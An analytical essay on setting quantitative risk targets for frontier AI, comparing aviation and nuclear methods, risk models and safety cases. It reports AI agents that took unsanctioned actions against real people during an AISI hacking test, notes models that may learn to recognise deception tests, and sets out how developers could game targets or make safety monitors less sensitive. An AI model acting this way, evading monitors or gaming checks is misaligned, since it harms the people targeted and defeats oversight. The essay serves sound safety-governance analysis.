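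A limit per model fits a company's decision to release a model. Kasirzadeh (2024) objects in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that several models may cause a catastrophe together, or that one may contribute indirectly through a long chain of events. A limit per model also ignores how many people use the model, and it can miss accidents before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability, when no customer was using them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally.

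A limit per training run would cover accidents during training but nothing that happens after release. A developer could also split one long run into two and halve the average risk per run without making anything safer.

Risk per task is the easiest to measure, but it leaves out how many tasks there are. Suppose a model causes a serious incident once in 10 million tasks and handles a billion tasks a year, so it causes 100 incidents a year. Its successor causes one in 50 million tasks but handles 20 billion a year. Risk per task has fallen by 80 percent, but incidents have risen to 400 a year. Tasks also differ in length. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out that a model that works on a problem for a long time has more opportunities to take an unwanted action, so a day-long task and a one-minute task should not count equally.

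A regulator could combine a yearly total with a rate, as aviation did, by capping serious incidents for the year and giving each developer a share. A developer that was allowed 100 serious incidents and expected to handle 20 billion tasks could aim for no more than one incident per 200 million tasks. If use doubled, the permitted rate would halve.

### A baseline that expires

Aviation regulators took their baseline from decades of accidents. AI has a much shorter record, and many of the systems in it are no longer in use. A popular model may still handle hundreds of millions of tasks within weeks. By the rule of three, 300 million tasks without a particular failure would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most one in 100 million. But the developer has to be able to detect the failure, and has to start counting again with the next model.

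A new model can also behave worse than earlier ones. In September 2026 AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the scope of its task more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. According to The Next Web, Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. A baseline measured on Sol would have understated Astra's rate by a factor of nearly five.

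Best practice changes just as quickly. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), on a test that went wrong that July, describes open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in evaluations of advanced models. AISI now wants evaluators to justify internet access each time they grant it. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) held that training such models responsibly meant giving them no live internet access. A rule based on common practice in June would have permitted arrangements that the people running them soon gave up.

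That leaves risks people already bear as a benchmark. A former ExxonMobil engineer wrote *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superintelligent AI for now. The engineer estimates that the highest risk a well-run American refinery routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death, about the same as an American's risk of dying in a car crash. For hazards that could poison a city, the industry demands many more layers of protection. These figures do not go out of date when a new AI model appears, but they are useful only if someone can estimate the AI risk to compare with them.

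### Incidents and evaluations

A count of incidents is the most direct evidence, but it depends on how many incidents people notice. AISI's agents had been misbehaving for up to three days when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI is now searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody saw. Suppose a company has 10 incidents in one year and detects and reports two of them, then has six the next year and detects and reports five. Its reported count would more than double even though the company had become safer.

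Evaluations before deployment can miss problems. When OpenAI employees began using a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways the earlier tests had not captured, and the company paused access while it wrote new tests.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a model's abilities are a source of risk and that a test score for those abilities is only one input to an estimate of harm. A regulator can't tell from a score of 90 percent on a hacking test who will use the model, against whom, or how much damage they will do.

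Training a model to pass a test can make the result weaker evidence. The MIRI engineer borrows a distinction between evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, and hidden ones, such as a flat spare in the boot. If a developer trains a model until it passes a test for deception, the model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the test, in which case the developer has turned an evident failure into a hidden one.

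### Ten runs in 122

AISI's July test gives enough detail for a worked example. AISI ran a hacking challenge in simulated networks 122 times, using agents based on seven models. The agents had internet access, and the developers' filters were off. In 10 of the runs, an agent took action on the live internet against real people or organisations without being told to. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

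rate: 10 ÷ 122 = 8.2 percent of runs

95 percent interval: about 4 to 15 percent

The models differed a great deal, so the average depends on how often AISI happened to run each one.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Below about 7% |
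| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

If AISI had run Mythos 5 all 122 times at the same rate, it would have counted about 26 such runs.

The intervals are too narrow because they were calculated as if the events were independent, when, like the three Fukushima meltdowns, they were connected. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. If the 10 runs came from only three independent starts, the rate of such starts would be 2.5 percent, with an interval from about 0.5 to 7 percent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by the intended route, which probably encouraged it to look for another, though agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too.

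If all 122 runs had been clean, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 3/122, or about one in 41, on the rate of runs with unsanctioned action. An organisation that ran 10,000 such tests a year could still have expected unsanctioned action in up to about 250 of them.

Neither result gives a yearly chance of catastrophe, which depends on two more numbers:

catastrophes a year = runs a year × chance of unsanctioned action × chance that the action ends in catastrophe

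If developers and customers carried out a million similar runs a year, a rate of 8.2 percent would mean 82,000 runs with unsanctioned action. If one in a million of those ended in catastrophe, there would be a catastrophe about every 12 years. If one in a trillion did, the yearly chance would be about 8 in 100 million, still above Russell's ceiling. The test hardly helps to choose between these two figures. It found ten cases of unsanctioned action, none catastrophic, which shows only that the chance of catastrophe is probably below about 26 percent per case. If none of the 122 runs had involved unsanctioned action, the test would have shown nothing about that chance.

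The million runs would also have to resemble AISI's, but most use of these models doesn't resemble those runs. AISI warns that it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings. It treats the result as evidence that the behaviour is possible, which the data support well.

### How a risk model is built

A quantitative risk model fills in the missing numbers with estimates. For deliberate misuse, the usual structure is

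yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

The analyst first estimates each number for a world without AI, then again for a world in which attackers have a particular model. As an invented example, consider criminals who extort money from small companies by locking their computers:

without AI: 100 groups × 20 attempts × 5% × $200,000 = $20 million

with AI: 130 groups × 30 attempts × 8% × $250,000 = $78 million

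No single number rises by more than 60 percent, but the total almost quadruples. Errors multiply as well. If each of the four estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are unrelated, the total could be off by a factor of about four, giving a range of $20 million, the same as the estimate without AI, to $312 million. If the experts are all too optimistic or all too pessimistic for the same reason, the total could be off by as much as a factor of 16.

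Steve Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, published nine models of this kind for cyberattacks in 2025. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The researchers split the chance of success into the steps of an attack, such as getting into the network and then moving between its computers, and estimated the chance that each step would succeed if the earlier ones had. The figures for a world without AI came mostly from data from before 2024.

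The study used two sets of test problems to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real weaknesses for which companies had paid rewards. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated, for example, how likely a given attacker would be to complete a given step with help from a model that could solve the problems up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess, a lower and an upper bound, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and estimated again. A computer drew thousands of combinations of values from the resulting ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

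The expert estimates took eight weeks and $10,000 for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company by attackers in the middle of a scale from hobbyists to leading states. For the other eight scenarios, the team used language models instead of experts. When the models also estimated the ransomware scenario, they gave similar probabilities to the experts but more conservative figures for quantities such as the number of attackers.

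In the human estimates, median damage was higher with the best agents of late 2025 than without AI, and higher still with imagined agents that could solve every test problem. The range was also much wider for the imagined agents, because the experts had seen what current agents could do but had to guess about the imagined ones. Damage depended far more on BountyBench scores than on Cybench scores, probably because the BountyBench problems are harder and more realistic. Getting into the network was the second-largest obstacle for attackers without AI and for those with 2025 agents, but it mattered less for attackers with the imagined agents. A company could use that finding to choose which defences to buy, even if the dollar figures were badly wrong.

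The team had not yet checked the models against real incidents. The team also assumed that defences stay the same as AI improves and that the inputs are independent. SaferAI itself advises against basing decisions directly on the estimates without further validation.

### Multiplying guesses or asking for the answer

Critics of this approach would rather describe the AI model to experts and ask them to estimate the yearly damage. They argue that a chain of multiplied guesses can leave out the most important factors. For example, if AI makes an attack very profitable, many more criminals will try it. Companies will then spend more on defence, and the easiest victims will already have been hit. An expert who gives one overall figure can allow for all of these effects, including any that the designer of a fixed formula left out. They also suspect that experts agree on narrow questions partly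 because the designer has already made the disputed choices.

In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for overall estimates of biological risk. The median expert estimated a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4 percent if strong safeguards were also in place. These estimates are much easier to compare with a target than test scores. But they don't show whether the experts expected more people to try to cause an epidemic or a larger share of attempts to succeed, and a government would respond differently to each.

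Defenders of the detailed models reply that their method exposes such assumptions. Two experts may answer a broad question differently only because they imagined different attackers. If both write down the parts of their estimates, a reader can see that one expects twice as many attempts as the other, and can look for data on attempts. The early nuclear risk assessments were useful in this way. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was heavily criticized for its numbers, but it identified small leaks and human errors as major sources of risk four years before Three Mile Island.

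The critics are probably right about the total, because nobody can test how many criminals a new model will attract in the way that reactor analysts could test pumps and valves. The defenders are right that a single figure gives a reader almost nothing to check. Asking the same experts for both the detailed estimates and a direct estimate of the total would take little extra work. If the detailed model gave $78 million and the experts' direct answer was $500 million, either the formula had left something out or the experts had not thought through their answer.

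Estimates for loss of control rest on even less evidence. The MIRI engineer uses a 5 to 10 percent chance of human extinction, taken from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. That figure covers the whole field with no time limit, so it can't be compared directly with a yearly limit for one plant. The engineer also makes the more practical complaint that no major AI developer appeared to have published an estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions, whereas companies in mature industries give decision-makers such estimates.

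### Do the methods transfer?

Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, told The Straits Times (*AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*) that two aviation practices would suit AI: testing high-risk systems thoroughly before use, and investigating accidents to prevent the next one without assigning blame. Neither practice requires estimating a probability. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against certain events with estimates of the remaining risk. They go further than Shahidi, proposing that developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a threshold set in advance.

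Touzet and colleagues accept that the guarantees are the harder part to copy. Engineers design a reactor's parts and can explain what each one does. Developers produce an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and they cannot guarantee its safety by inspecting those numbers. The paper therefore calls for research into AI systems that could be proved safe.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, by a physicist who used to work at an engineering firm, makes the best case that the methods assume too much. High-reliability engineers know exactly what a device should do and under what conditions. They also understand it well enough to predict its test results numerically, so a surprising result exposes a gap in their understanding. A bridge designer can state how far the bridge may sway in a given wind. Nobody could write such a specification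 for an AI that founds and runs a company, because much of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of.

The physicist still thinks the methods are necessary. An AI able to seize power would have to behave well the first time it had the chance, just as a probe sent into the sun's outer atmosphere has to work the first time. The physicist considers deep understanding and demanding tests the minimum for that, and thinks AI developers are nowhere near meeting it.

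One reply is that a specification only has to list what the AI must not do. The physicist answers that a clever system will find loopholes in any list, and that nobody knows how to verify that the system follows the list's intent. Another reply is to aim for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting a particular kind of hack 99.99 percent of the time. The physicist compares this to testing a car at low speed on a dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain.

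AISI's incident supports both sides. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving real people, because the instruction had not seemed necessary with earlier models. This is the kind of gap in a specification that the physicist expects. But the remedy didn't require a complete specification. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method that starts from the outcomes to prevent and works back to the conditions that allow them. Here the condition was an open internet connection, which AISI is now restricting.

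Redundancy carries over to AI less well than it may appear to. AI monitors that are copies of the same model will probably miss the same dangerous actions, just as identical pumps can fail from the same cause. AISI's agents also used one another's work, a problem that doesn't arise with pumps.

For an AI system with a fixed job, such as sorting medical scans, the engineers who want to import the methods have the much stronger argument. For a general-purpose agent, Ziosi and colleagues point out that even the first step is difficult. Risk management normally begins with a product's intended use and foreseeable misuse, but most organisations in the field don't systematically list the possible misuses.

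### Safety cases

People who doubt that anyone can yet calculate the risk often prefer a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. British nuclear operators have long had to produce safety cases.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments that an AI developer could make for a system's safety. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from causing one, that it can be trusted although it could do harm, or that other AI systems that have earned trust judge it to be safe. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), cases for the systems of that time could rest on inability, which evaluations can support. The inability argument fails once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and the other three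 need evidence about safeguards and motives that is harder to get.

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case should ideally end with a bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or releasing a system. It published only sketches, and expected that a full case could run to hundreds of pages. Touzet and colleagues object that safety cases don't normally estimate how likely or severe a harm is, or search for every route to it, so they need a risk model to support them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come from safety assurance, find serious limitations in the safety cases that AI alignment researchers have drafted so far.

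In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI aspires to turn these documents into full safety cases, but doubts that they can be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of ability.

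The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should stop rewarding models that cheat on their tasks. They should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which training stops. Developers should isolate the training computers, use partly trained models to look for ways out, keep records that nobody can alter, and monitor agents live, with an automatic pause. Most of these are requirements for equipment and procedure, similar to the barriers that the NRC requires whatever a risk assessment shows. The guidelines don't apply to models already in use. OpenAI reported in November that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now needs a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to release.

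In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the proposal might not be enough but would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI carried out all of it. That seems fair, because the documents would at least record what the company believed before a run, and an investigator could compare them with what happened.

### Targets a developer could meet today, and how to meet them without becoming safer

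People who trust risk models could support a ceiling on estimated damage in one scenario. For example, a new AI model might be allowed to raise the estimated yearly damage from ransomware at small companies by at most 20 percent over a fixed baseline. A developer could pass by adjusting the estimates that go into the risk model. Lowering each of the four inputs by 15 percent, a change experts might not notice, cuts the result by 48 percent. The developer could also use Cybench scores when BountyBench scores would give a higher figure, since the damage estimate is less sensitive to Cybench. A regulator can prevent some of this by fixing the formula and having an outsider choose the experts, both before anyone tests the AI model.

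Engineers who favour narrow reliability could support a target rate on a standard test, such as no unsanctioned action in 300 runs, which gives an upper bound of one in 100 at 95 percent confidence. A model with a true rate of one in 100 has about a 5 percent chance of passing, but a developer that tests 20 versions of it has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one pass to submit. Choosing easy tasks could also help the developer pass, since AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks make agents more likely to transgress. The regulator would therefore need to see every attempt and keep the tasks secret.

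People who think a full specification is impossible could still support banning particular conditions, such as live internet access during training. An inspector can check for such access, and OpenAI already has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated system. But a company could easily evade the ban by relabeling the work from "training" to "internal use", where the ban doesn't apply. The same agent could then do the same task with an open connection.

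A company can also set targets for how quickly it responds to safety concerns. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring raises a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing it covers, which gives the company a reason to cut back on it. Making the monitors less sensitive would reduce the number of alerts and make the deadline easier to meet, but the monitors would miss dangerous actions more often. An auditor could test for this by planting known bad actions and counting how many the monitors catch.

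Supporters of safety cases could require that no training run continue until reviewers outside the team have accepted a written case. But everybody may treat the document as paperwork for a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and that they had left about 40 percent of the hazards open.
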